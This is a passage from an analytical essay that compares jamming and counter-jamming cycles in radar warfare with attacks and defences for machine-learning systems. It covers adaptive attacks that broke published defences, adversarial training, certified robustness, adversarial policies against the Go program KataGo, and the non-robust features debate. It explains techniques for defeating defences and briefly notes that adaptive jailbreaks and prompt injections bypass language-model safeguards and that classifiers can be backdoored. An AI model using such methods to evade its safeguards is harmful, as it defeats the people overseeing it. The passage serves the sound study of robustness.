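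Aircraft could also combine jamming with tactics. Some jamming was too weak to defeat a missile on its own but made its steering sluggish, so a weaving aircraft could escape. Hyatt claims that one such combination, devised at APL, cut the effectiveness of a Vietnamese missile system "to near zero". He doesn't name the system, but if he means the SA-2, the American losses of 1972 contradict him and are a reason to treat his other sweeping claims with caution.

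### Monopulse tracking

A monopulse radar listens through several beams at once, pointed in slightly different directions, and compares the strength of the signal in each. In one common form, with a left beam and a right beam, it calculates

direction error = k · (L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the signals in the two beams and k is a constant for that antenna. Suppose L is 6 and R is 4. The ratio is 0.2. If a jammer on the target doubles the signal, L becomes 12 and R becomes 8, and the ratio is still 0.2. The jammer's operator can change the total as fast as he likes, but every change affects both beams equally and cancels out. The radar can do this with a single pulse, hence the name.

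Engineers at the University of Texas and MIT had already worked out monopulse systems in the 1940s, but one MIT design needed 98 vacuum tubes, too many to package easily in a missile. The designers of Talos, a long-range missile fired from ships, chose a simpler scanning system instead. In the early 1960s, solid-state electronics made monopulse practical, and APL built it into a new version of Talos.

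Because monopulse alone wasn't enough, APL also drew up a set of design rules and found that breaking any of them probably made a design vulnerable to some jammer. In the new Talos, for example, the same circuits tracked both echoes and jamming, which removed the delay that blinking jammers had exploited.

A naval laboratory in California then tested the guidance hardware for several years. Its staff used detailed knowledge of the missile to design new kinds of jamming, much like a white-box attack on a learned system, and mostly used the settings that gave the missile the most trouble. The Navy also fired missiles at jamming targets. The missiles passed closer to these targets than to ones that weren't jamming, because they could home in on the jamming signal. In 1992 Hyatt knew of no jamming pattern that would have beaten this guidance, even if the target manoeuvred.

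His evidence comes from trials, which could have missed a better enemy jammer because the enemy would have kept it secret. He also concedes that some later missiles performed less well. But the tests were demanding, and he reports an advantage of about 30 years, far longer than any other described so far.

One weakness of monopulse radar is cross-eye jamming, in which an aircraft transmits from two widely spaced antennas. The two signals are nearly equal in strength but opposite in phase, and they combine at the radar into a wave that seems to come from somewhere else. Du Plessis's doctoral thesis, *A Comprehensive Investigation of Retrodirective Cross-Eye Jamming*, describes the technique as effective against monopulse radars, which are "largely immune to other forms of jamming". The signals must be closely matched and strong enough to swamp the aircraft's own echo.

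Decoys are a simpler answer. An aircraft can tow or drop a small jammer, which may put two sources in the radar's beam. In an APL chamber test, conventional monopulse processing followed only the stronger source, the jammer, while a newer method tracked both. By the early 1960s, APL had concluded that a single sensor probably couldn't defeat decoys, and it began to study missiles that combined radar with infrared.

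### Making noise more expensive

Frequency agility means changing the radar's frequency often and unpredictably. A jammer that can't predict the next frequency has to cover every one that the radar might use. Take the radar from the earlier example, with a burn-through range of 31 km against a jammer spread over 20 times the radar's bandwidth. If the radar starts hopping over a band ten times as wide, the jammer has to spread its power over 200 times the bandwidth. Only a tenth as much reaches the radar's channel. In the formula for the ratio of jamming to echo, distance is squared, so the burn-through range grows by the square root of ten:

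31 km × √10 ≈ 98 km

The jammer needs ten times the power to bring the range back to 31 km. Against a jammer that stays at a fixed distance while other aircraft attack, the range grows only by a factor of about 1.8, the fourth root of ten.

A jammer can avoid spreading its power across many frequencies by measuring each pulse and immediately retuning to match it. But if the jammer is on the target aircraft, its noise starts only after the pulse has arrived, so the front edge of the aircraft's echo reaches the radar before the noise does. A radar that tracks this edge can still measure the range. To measure speed, however, a frequency-hopping radar usually has to stay on one frequency long enough to compare several echoes, which gives the jammer time to find that frequency.

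Pulse compression increases the energy in each pulse without blurring the range. The radar sends a long pulse with a pattern in its phase or frequency, and the receiver compares everything that comes back with a stored copy. Energy that matches the pattern adds up to a short, sharp peak. For example, a 50-microsecond pulse with a bandwidth of 2 megahertz compresses to 0.5 microseconds, so the radar can separate aircraft 75 metres apart instead of 7.5 km apart. With the same peak power, the long pulse carries 100 times the energy of a plain 0.5-microsecond pulse. Random noise doesn't match the pattern, so a noise jammer needs 100 times the power to have the same effect. The radar normally can't receive while it transmits, so the long pulse leaves it blind to targets within 7.5 km.

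Microwave Journal's *DRFM Jammer Test Solutions* traces the technique to the Second World War and says that, together with improved transmitters, it made barrage jamming from a distance relatively ineffective. APL later added a version with a random pattern to some of the Navy's fire-control radars.

Sidelobe control reduces interference from jammers outside the radar's main beam. Every antenna also has weaker beams, called sidelobes, through which a powerful jammer can interfere. If the antenna is a thousand times less sensitive in a sidelobe than in the main beam, a jammer there needs a thousand times the power to have the same effect. A better antenna might raise that to ten thousand. Radars can also use small extra antennas to pick up the jamming, then subtract a scaled copy of it from the main signal. Each extra antenna can cancel roughly one jammer, so several jammers in different directions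 can overwhelm the system. Neither method helps much against a jammer in the main beam, where the EB-66's jamming had worked best over North Vietnam.

### Copying the pulse

The most important countermeasure to pulse compression was to send the radar a copy of its own pulse instead of noise. A digital radio-frequency memory converts an incoming signal into numbers, stores them and rebuilds the signal on demand, as EMSOPEDIA's *Digital Radio Frequency Memory DRFM for ECM applications* explains. The copy includes the pattern, so the radar compresses it like a real echo, and the jammer no longer needs 100 times the power. The jammer can use the copy to deceive the radar, or send many copies to fill the screen with false aircraft.

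Microwave Journal's earliest reference to the device is an article from early 1975, about 30 years after the invention of pulse compression. That gap overstates how long the radars had the advantage, because pulse compression took time to enter service, and a published article doesn't show when the jammers entered service.

The memory jammer succeeded partly because it is a general design too. It copies whatever pulse arrives, so its builder doesn't need to know the radar's pattern in advance. But it can't copy a pulse before receiving it, so if the radar changes the pattern with every pulse, the false echoes can appear only farther away than the jammer. RF Essentials, a vendor's glossary and a weak source, lists monopulse radars among those that such jammers can deceive. That is true of range and speed, but a copy sent from a single antenna on the aircraft still reveals the aircraft's true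 direction.

| General design | What it makes ineffective or costly | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Monopulse | Jamming timed to a rotating beam | Cross-eye jamming, decoys |
| Frequency agility | Noise on one frequency | Very wide noise, rapid retuning, copied pulses |
| Pulse compression | Random noise | Copied pulses |
| Sidelobe control | Jamming from the side | Jamming in the main beam, many jammers at once |

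### Threat libraries

Modern aircraft still use fixes for particular threats, now in software. A warning receiver measures the frequency, pulse length and pulse rate of each signal and compares them with a library of known radars. A match can identify the radar, and a jammer can then apply the response stored for it. The US Air Force keeps this information in mission data files. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, the files also help an F-35's systems distinguish friend from foe.

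Air Combat Command's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* lists four steps in the loop that a new signal starts: detecting the emission, analysing its effect, reprogramming the files and sending them to the units. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) recounts that this could take weeks or months during the Cold War, because the signal had to go to a laboratory and the fix had to come back.

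In 2023 Colonel Joshua Koslov, who commanded the Air Force wing responsible for this work, said that the wing had been updating F-15s and B-52s every three months. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that his goal was three hours. He later told a C4ISRNET webcast that more than half of the 70 systems his wing handled could meet that goal. His successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, told DefenseScoop (2024) that even three hours was "not fast enough for me", but later that year he had not yet found an automation tool that convinced him.

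The commanders reported these times, and Koslov didn't identify the systems. Older aircraft are harder to update because many have decades-old electronics and their own data formats. An official account on DVIDS describes one complete update cycle, in which an E-3G radar aircraft sent data to the ground during a flight. Specialists analysed it, corrected the file and sent it back within an hour for loading during the same mission.

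The three hours start only once someone has noticed and recorded the new signal, and the figure applies only if the aircraft's hardware can produce a suitable response. American crews needed a different transmitter, for example, to counter the new radar band that appeared over North Vietnam in 1972.

Libraries also make their users depend on whoever maintains them. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Unit Prepares For Ukraine F-16 EW Support*, a small American unit updated the library files in Ukraine's donated F-16s before delivery and expected to keep updating them.

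### Learning during the mission

Digital radars can change their signals in software, so a radar may look unfamiliar even if its owner has used it for years. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gives this as the reason for its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme, an example of cognitive electronic warfare. Cognitive systems try to work out a response to an unfamiliar signal during the mission. They measure the signal, try a form of jamming, detect how the enemy's transmissions change, and adjust.

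The published evidence is thin and comes largely from the companies involved. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) claims success in a "closed-loop test environment" and announces another phase of work against advanced American radars, but gives no scores. BLADE, a sister DARPA programme, dealt with radio communications instead of radar. Its contractors flew a small aircraft that collected signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) reports that the system countered new threats "in minutes, not months".

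A jammer that adapts in minutes may be fast enough against a radio network, but a missile leaves less time. Nalty writes that the SA-2 flew for about 23 seconds before its warhead armed. If a jammer has ten techniques and needs three seconds to test each, it will take 30 seconds to find the right one in the worst case. It is also hard to tell whether jamming has worked, because the jammer can observe only what the enemy transmits. A radar crew who know this can keep transmitting normally after losing the target, or change their signal to suggest that useless jamming has worked.

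Recent tests have mostly shown faster sharing of information. *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates* (Trevithick, April 2026) reported a trial in which an American jamming pod received updates by satellite. Popular Science's *The Air Force wants to start using its ‘Angry Kitten’ system* quotes a description of the pod's development as using "novel machine-learning software", but sending the pod new data from outside is faster reprogramming, not learning in flight.

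In July 2026, L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test in which drones detected and characterised unknown threats, and Shield AI's software then rerouted the drones following them through a safe area without human input. The companies had simulated this in March. Routing a drone around a radar that nobody has studied is useful, but it is easier than jamming the radar, because the drone needs to know only roughly where the radar is and how far it reaches.

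### Fooling the classifier

A system that learns to recognise signals also gives the enemy something new to attack. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, tested a neural network that identified 11 types of modulation, the ways in which a radio signal carries information. An interfering signal designed to mislead the network, with a tenth of the real signal's power, cut its accuracy by half. Random noise of equal power did much less damage. An attack prepared on a substitute network worked almost as well as one made with full knowledge of the target. *A Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) instead proposes planting a hidden weakness in the classifier in advance.

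*Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) finds that existing attacks on signal classifiers fail if the receiver filters the signal first, and looks for adversarial examples that work despite the filtering. The exchange resembles the older cycle but is much faster, although so far it has been mostly between researchers.

A more recent test comes closest to radar. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attacked nine neural networks that identify which kind of jamming a radar faces. Attacks prepared on one network and used on another succeeded 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for the best earlier method. With access to the target itself, attacks succeeded 85 per cent of the time. The rate depended on the types of network involved. Attacks prepared on recurrent networks, which read a signal step by step, succeeded only 43 per cent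 of the time against transformers, which compare all its parts at once. Attacks prepared on transformers succeeded 71 per cent of the time against recurrent networks. Knowing the enemy's type of network would therefore still help an attacker. All the tests were simulated, and a real radar might behave differently.

A successful attack of this kind may lead the radar to choose the wrong counter-countermeasure, but it doesn't hide an aircraft. The wrong choice is serious if the radar depends on identifying the jammer first. Misidentifying the jamming does much less harm to a monopulse radar, because its measurement of direction doesn't depend on the kind of jamming it faces.

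### Which lasted longer?

| Measure | In use from | Effective reply | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fixes for single jammers | 1950s | A different pattern of jamming | Not given |
| Pods tuned to the Fan Song radar's band | Early 1967 | A lower radar frequency, November 1967 | 10 months |
| Monopulse missile guidance | 1960s | Decoys and cross-eye jamming; no other onboard jamming known to Hyatt by 1992 | About 30 years against the attacks it was meant to stop |
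| Pulse compression | Invented in the Second World War | Digital memory jammers, described by 1975 | Up to 30 years, less in service |
| Mission data files | Cold War | Any signal that the file doesn't cover | Until the next new signal |

Going by these dates, general designs lasted for decades and specific fixes for months. The comparison somewhat overstates how long general designs last, because engineers are more likely to write about those that worked. Still, the gap is too large for this selection bias to explain easily. General designs last longer because an enemy can get around a stored response by changing a setting, but needs a second antenna or a separate decoy to get around monopulse.

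Radar therefore supports the early prediction that general designs outlast specific fixes. Monopulse fits less well with the prediction that leads are temporary, because jammer designers didn't catch up and the competition shifted to decoys and distant jammers instead.

General designs were also slow to arrive. The Navy did not have monopulse in all its fire-control radars until the mid-1980s, some 40 years after engineers worked out the principle. Israel could not have waited for such a refit during the 19-day war of 1973, but a new mission data file might have reached its pilots in time if their aircraft had carried suitable jammers. Armed forces need specific fixes to survive current threats, and general designs so that they need new fixes less often.

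To choose general designs, APL's engineers assumed that opponents would learn a missile's main features before it entered service, and asked what those opponents could do within their means. The nearest counterpart for learned systems is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it so that it learns to resist them. But monopulse removed the radar's reliance on the quantity that jammers had been corrupting, while adversarial training usually changes only how the model processes the sensor's measurements.

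## Have defences for learned systems lasted?

Opponents in electronic warfare hide their results, so historians often have to guess when a countermeasure began to work. Researchers who attack and defend learned systems publish theirs, usually with the code, so the dates are much more certain. In this research, the adversarial example is the countermeasure, and a defence that restores the model's accuracy is the counter-countermeasure. The next countermeasure is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence.

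### How to test a defence

Most published defences claim to work even against a white-box attacker, provided he changes each picture only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures that the RAND team also used, the usual limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent of the range for each pixel. Within that limit, the attacker repeats a step like this one:

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

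This extends the RAND team's formula, in which L is the model's error. Here α is the size of each step, and Proj brings any pixel beyond the limit back within it. The RAND test used one step, while *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000.

An attacker makes the attack adaptive mainly by choosing L to suit the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) read each defence's paper and code to find a reason it might fail, then wrote an L that targeted that weakness. They ran the attack and used what they learned to improve it. They found that even a complicated defence often depends on one or two components, so the attack can be simple.

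Athalye and colleagues list some signs that an attack failed only because it was poorly made. One is that it fails even with no limit on changes to the picture, when it should always succeed because the attacker can replace the whole picture. Another is that an attacker who can see inside the model does worse than one who can't.

### Three audits

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner conducted the first large audit, testing ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Adaptive attacks evaded all ten, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

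In February 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and one partly, nearly three months before the conference opened. All seven had made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the model's errors. Some first cleaned up the picture with a process that had no usable gradient. The researchers ran the cleaning step normally but calculated the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged, an approximation close enough to work. Other defences altered the picture at random, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many alterations.

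The partly broken defence kept 55 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues thought that a perfect version would have scored zero, and that imperfections in the real one had hindered their attack.

Researchers improved how they tested their defences after this. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none had tried adaptive attacks on their own work in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen more defences from leading conferences and got past every one. Most added no robustness. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

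| Audit | Defences tested | Broken | Age of the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | Not given |
| Athalye and colleagues, February 2018 | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly | Accepted by a conference that had not yet met |
| Tramèr and colleagues, February 2020 | 13 | 13 | About two years at most |

These ages overstate how long the defences could have resisted attack, because they include the time before anyone seriously tried to break them. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which records an attack keystroke by keystroke, gives a better idea of the effort involved. The attack took two and a half hours from first opening the code to the final break, which the paper describes as fairly typical.

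Tramèr and colleagues chose each defence to illustrate a different idea rather than sampling at random, but they reported on every defence they selected. All but one of the teams they contacted agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

Defences for language models have fared no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which hide commands in material the model reads. Testing also remains poor. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's models, notes that many academic evaluations still use attacks that take no account of the defence.

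As a group, these specific defences have done worse than the fixes in electronic warfare. American jamming pods worked for about ten months before the North Vietnamese, who were being bombed and had no copy of the pods, adapted to them. Many of the defences in the audits had never worked against a competent attacker.

### Who can run the attack?

Few people had the skill to do these audits. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that someone always has to tune them to the defence. If that were still true, the shortage of experts would give defenders some protection.

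Five years later, two members of that team helped build a test of whether a language model could break defences without human help. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave models the code of published defences and asked them for successful attacks. Their agent broke 75 per cent of the defences written as classroom-style exercises but only 13 per cent of the real ones. A stronger language model broke more of the real defences (21 per cent) but fewer of the exercises (54 per cent), so the exercise score was a poor guide to how well a model would handle researchers' untidy code.

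These figures date from March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so they are probably a minimum for newer models. Even at 21 per cent, an attacker could run the agent against every new defence and pay only for computing. Designers can run the same agent before they release a defence, which should weed out the weakest ones, but a released defence still fails if a single attack works.

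### Adversarial training

The two defences that didn't depend on hiding the gradient in the 2018 audit both used adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, presents attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel

Inside the square brackets, the attacker picks the change δ, limited to ε per pixel, that makes the model f most wrong about a picture x whose true class is y. E averages this error over all the training pictures, and the designer chooses the weights θ that minimise this average. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of pictures, adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting errors, and repeats with new attacks on the adjusted model.

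Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each round of training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

Researchers measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack. In the 2018 audit, Madry's model had a robust accuracy of 47 per cent on CIFAR-10. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, now compares such models using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A 2019 model scores 59.5 per cent there, and the best score had reached about 71 per cent by 2023. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best model at 75.3 per cent.

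That is a gain of about 28 percentage points since 2018, though the first score came from a different set of attacks. The gain stopped in 2024, the date of the newest model on the leaderboard that Bunzel examined. This doesn't prove that progress has ended, because researchers may have stopped submitting models. The scores may also be too high. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may yet be found.

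Robust models are also worse at classifying unaltered pictures. The best one gets 93.6 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5 per cent. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models scored 7.6 points lower on average. On ImageNet, a harder set of larger photographs, the most robust model gets 78.8 per cent of unaltered pictures right, compared with 91 per cent for the best ordinary model. Its robust accuracy is 62.1 per cent, with alterations limited to half the size allowed on CIFAR-10.

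More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes, the best of which reached 74 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Extrapolating the trend, they predict that accuracy will level off at around 90 per cent, and that reaching that level with current methods would take 25,000 of today's leading AI chips about 3,000 years. In a small study, people also scored only around 90 per cent on the attacked pictures, because some of the changes had made the original label wrong. A perfect score may therefore be impossible, but the best model is still about 15 points below the human level.

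Adversarial training has lasted. Attackers have been trying to break it since 2017, and they have lowered the scores of individual models without showing that the method fails. By that measure, it is this field's closest equivalent to the general radar designs that lasted for decades. But its protection is incomplete, and Athalye and colleagues warn that training against one kind of change to the input gives only limited protection against others. The designer has to guess the attacker's limits in advance, much as the AIM-9P's designers had to guess what Soviet flares would be like.

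### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no attack within certain limits will change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn an ordinary classifier into a certified one:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise to each.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common answer.
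3. From the size of the majority, calculate how large a change the answer is certain to survive.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p the share of copies that gave the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and 84 per cent of the copies agree, R is about 0.5. An attacker can't overturn the majority unless the square root of the sum of his squared pixel changes is more than R, with 1 standing for the full range from black to white. The program has to estimate p from a sample, so there is a small, known chance that it grants a certificate wrongly.

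On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of the test pictures as correct for any change smaller than 0.5. A typical ImageNet picture, as the model receives it, contains about 150,000 numbers. An attacker who spreads a change of 0.5 evenly over all of them moves each by about a third of one step on the scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who puts all of it into a sticker covering 1 per cent of the picture moves each number there by about three steps. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a visible sticker or a coat of paint.

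*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes a "Shadow Attack" against certified defences. The attack changes a picture by more than the guarantee covers but keeps it looking natural, so the mathematics behind the guarantee still holds.

Within its limits, though, a certified defence can't be defeated by any future attacker, however clever, which makes it an exception to the prediction that leads are temporary. It also gives learned systems something close to a burn-through range, since the designer can calculate in advance where the countermeasure must fail. So far, the guarantee covers only small changes to the original picture, too small for it to be of much military use.

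### A contest over Go

The audits mostly record one attack on each defence. Experiments with the board game Go followed a longer exchange of attacks and defences. The conditions should have favoured the defender, because the attacker could only place stones or pass and the program under attack already played far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained an adversary program entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query the network for its response to any position.

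The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead, and its training took about 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary.

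The new adversary used the cyclic attack, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting stronger than the best human players. The adversary played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. Human experts also learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence. KataGo's developer had introduced the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that arise in the cyclic attack. The resulting versions never lost to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary, and by May 2023 it was winning nearly half its games. Tseng and colleagues repeated the retraining against later versions. They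 also found a different attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and the rules then prevented it from taking a stone in return.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran a countermeasure cycle in software. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries but often lost to new ones. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer to test whether the old type caused the vulnerability. The transformer was vulnerable too, and even lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

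| Defence | Next adversary | Adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Cyclic | 97% | 4,096 |
| Rule against early passing | Cyclic | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 47% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
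| More practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh cyclic | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh cyclic | 4% | 4,096 |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

Not all the rows are directly comparable, because KataGo is harder to beat when it searches more positions. But every defence lost a large share of games to some new adversary at a superhuman setting. The attacker usually needed much less computing than the defender. The adversary that exploited the gift of two stones used 6 per cent as much computing as the KataGo version it beat, and the ninth adversary used 26 per cent as much as its opponent.

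The cycle ran much as it had over North Vietnam, with each repair of KataGo lasting a few months at most before someone beat it. The attackers needed less invention, though, because apart from the early pass and the gift, they kept winning with variations on the ring of stones. KataGo had to learn to defend against each variation separately, whereas a human player who understood the trick could defend against them all. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But those attacks have to be found first, and in their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

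### Would an enemy in the field do as well?

Researchers let their attackers do things that an enemy in the field seldom can, such as read the model's weights, edit the sensor's picture directly and test each attempt at leisure. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) treats an attacker who can only send inputs and see the model's decisions as the most relevant threat to real systems. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fail against white-box attackers might still work against weaker ones. They might, because an expert with the code could find a typical flaw in an afternoon, but an enemy without it might not know that the defence existed.

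Secrecy is a weak basis for a defence, though, as the RAND test showed. Defences can also fail when the attacker can only query the model. Blacklight, for example, keeps a record of earlier inputs to recognise someone probing the model, but *The Adaptive Arms Race* reports that other researchers adapted existing attacks to get past it.

An enemy in the field also isn't limited, as a laboratory attacker is, to changing each pixel by 3 per cent. He can paint the whole vehicle, cover it with netting or park it under a tree, so a commander can't tell from even the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 how often his detector will miss a disguised tank.

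Partial robustness can still make the attacker's work much harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost 81 per cent of games to the fresh adversary when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. The attackers trained that adversary further, but it did no better at the higher setting. Another of their adversaries did win at that setting, but it took more than five times as much computing.

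The value of partial robustness also depends on how many times the attacker has to succeed. Suppose he wants to get four vehicles past a detector and has an independent chance of hiding each one. Against a detector with no robustness, he hides all four every time. If the detector resists 47 per cent of attacks, as Madry's model did on CIFAR-10, all four get through about 8 per cent of the time. If it resists 75 per cent, that falls to about 0.4 per cent. These odds hold only if he can't test his disguises on a copy of the detector first.

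## Do learned systems fail differently from engineered ones?

Defences for learned systems have mostly been defeated faster than radar designs were, which may mean that learned systems fail in ways that engineered ones don't. Alhajjar (2022) makes that case to a NATO audience in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, arguing that these methods were not designed to face intelligent opponents and that it is hard to predict when an attack will work or how the system will react.

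Hyatt complained that American missile programmes also neglected the opponent, so this problem isn't peculiar to AI. The more serious criticism is that AI systems fail unpredictably, which has several possible causes. Developers may be unable to identify the fault, and there may be no law that limits how small an attack can be. One attack may fool many systems, the owners may not notice it, and repairs may create new errors.

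### Can anyone name the fault?

The developers of a neural network usually can't list the features that fooled it, as Manclark could for the AIM-9P missile, because they never chose what it looks for. The best-known account of what such networks look for comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can calculate from a picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the right answer:

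E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker makes the most harmful change δ within his limit:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A cat's ears are a robust feature because a slight change to the picture doesn't remove them. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that pictures also contain non-robust features, which predict the class well but can flip with a slight change. People don't notice these features. Ordinary training rewards a network only for right answers, so the network uses both kinds.

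They tested this with a strange set of training pictures:

1. They took the CIFAR-10 pictures and chose a new class for each at random.
2. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class. To a person, a dog still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled the picture with the new class, so that a person would think the label was wrong.
4. They trained a fresh network on these pictures alone, then tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

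The fresh network got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a normally trained network. In a harder version, every picture in a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would have learned a consistently wrong rule. The network trained on this version still scored 43.7 per cent, so the tiny alterations must have carried information about the new class.

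Other researchers soon questioned how much this explained. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the altered pictures in the random version contained faint traces of visible features. These traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy. Most of the result still holds, and the objection applies less to the harder version because its visible features point to the wrong answer.

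*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some attacks use no such features. Nakkiran altered pictures so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained in the same way. When he repeated the harder version of the experiment with these pictures, the new network scored only 2.5 per cent on the true labels and 75.9 per cent on the wrong rule that a person would have learned from them. The alterations exploited a quirk of one network and carried almost no information about the new class.

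Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a network had to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones. A simple rule can do this even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But he gave a tenth of the training pictures the wrong label and trained the network until it had memorised them. A change of 0.01 then reversed almost all its answers. The network would have been robust if he had stopped the training early.

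Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that the fragile, or non-robust, features were real features. They trained networks on them with methods that don't need labels. One such method teaches a network to recognise that two altered copies came from the same picture. On a set of small photographs, it reached 78 per cent of its normal performance with robust features and only 7 per cent with non-robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers the more hopeful hypothesis that many non-robust features are small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If that is right, developers could name at least some of them.

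The newest work treats some attacks as exploiting features and others as exploiting bugs. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) test each altered picture on four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If the alteration changes their answers too, it has probably exploited a feature that all the networks learned; otherwise, it has found a bug in the original network. Very small alterations often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited shared features. A developer can use the test to distinguish the two kinds of fault, but not to identify the feature involved.

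Electronic warfare engineers can also be slow to diagnose a fault, even when they know every part of the system, as the US Air Force found with its own jammers during Linebacker II. But once they find the fault, they know which measurement the enemy is exploiting and can reason about what he will try next. A neural network's developers mostly have to search for the next attack by trial and error.

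### How small can a deception be?

A radar's crew can calculate how much noise will hide an aircraft at a given distance, but nobody has a comparable general equation for how much an enemy must change a picture to fool a neural network. Randomised smoothing, described in the previous section, guarantees that changes below a certain size won't alter the network's answer, but those changes are too small to matter much in the field.

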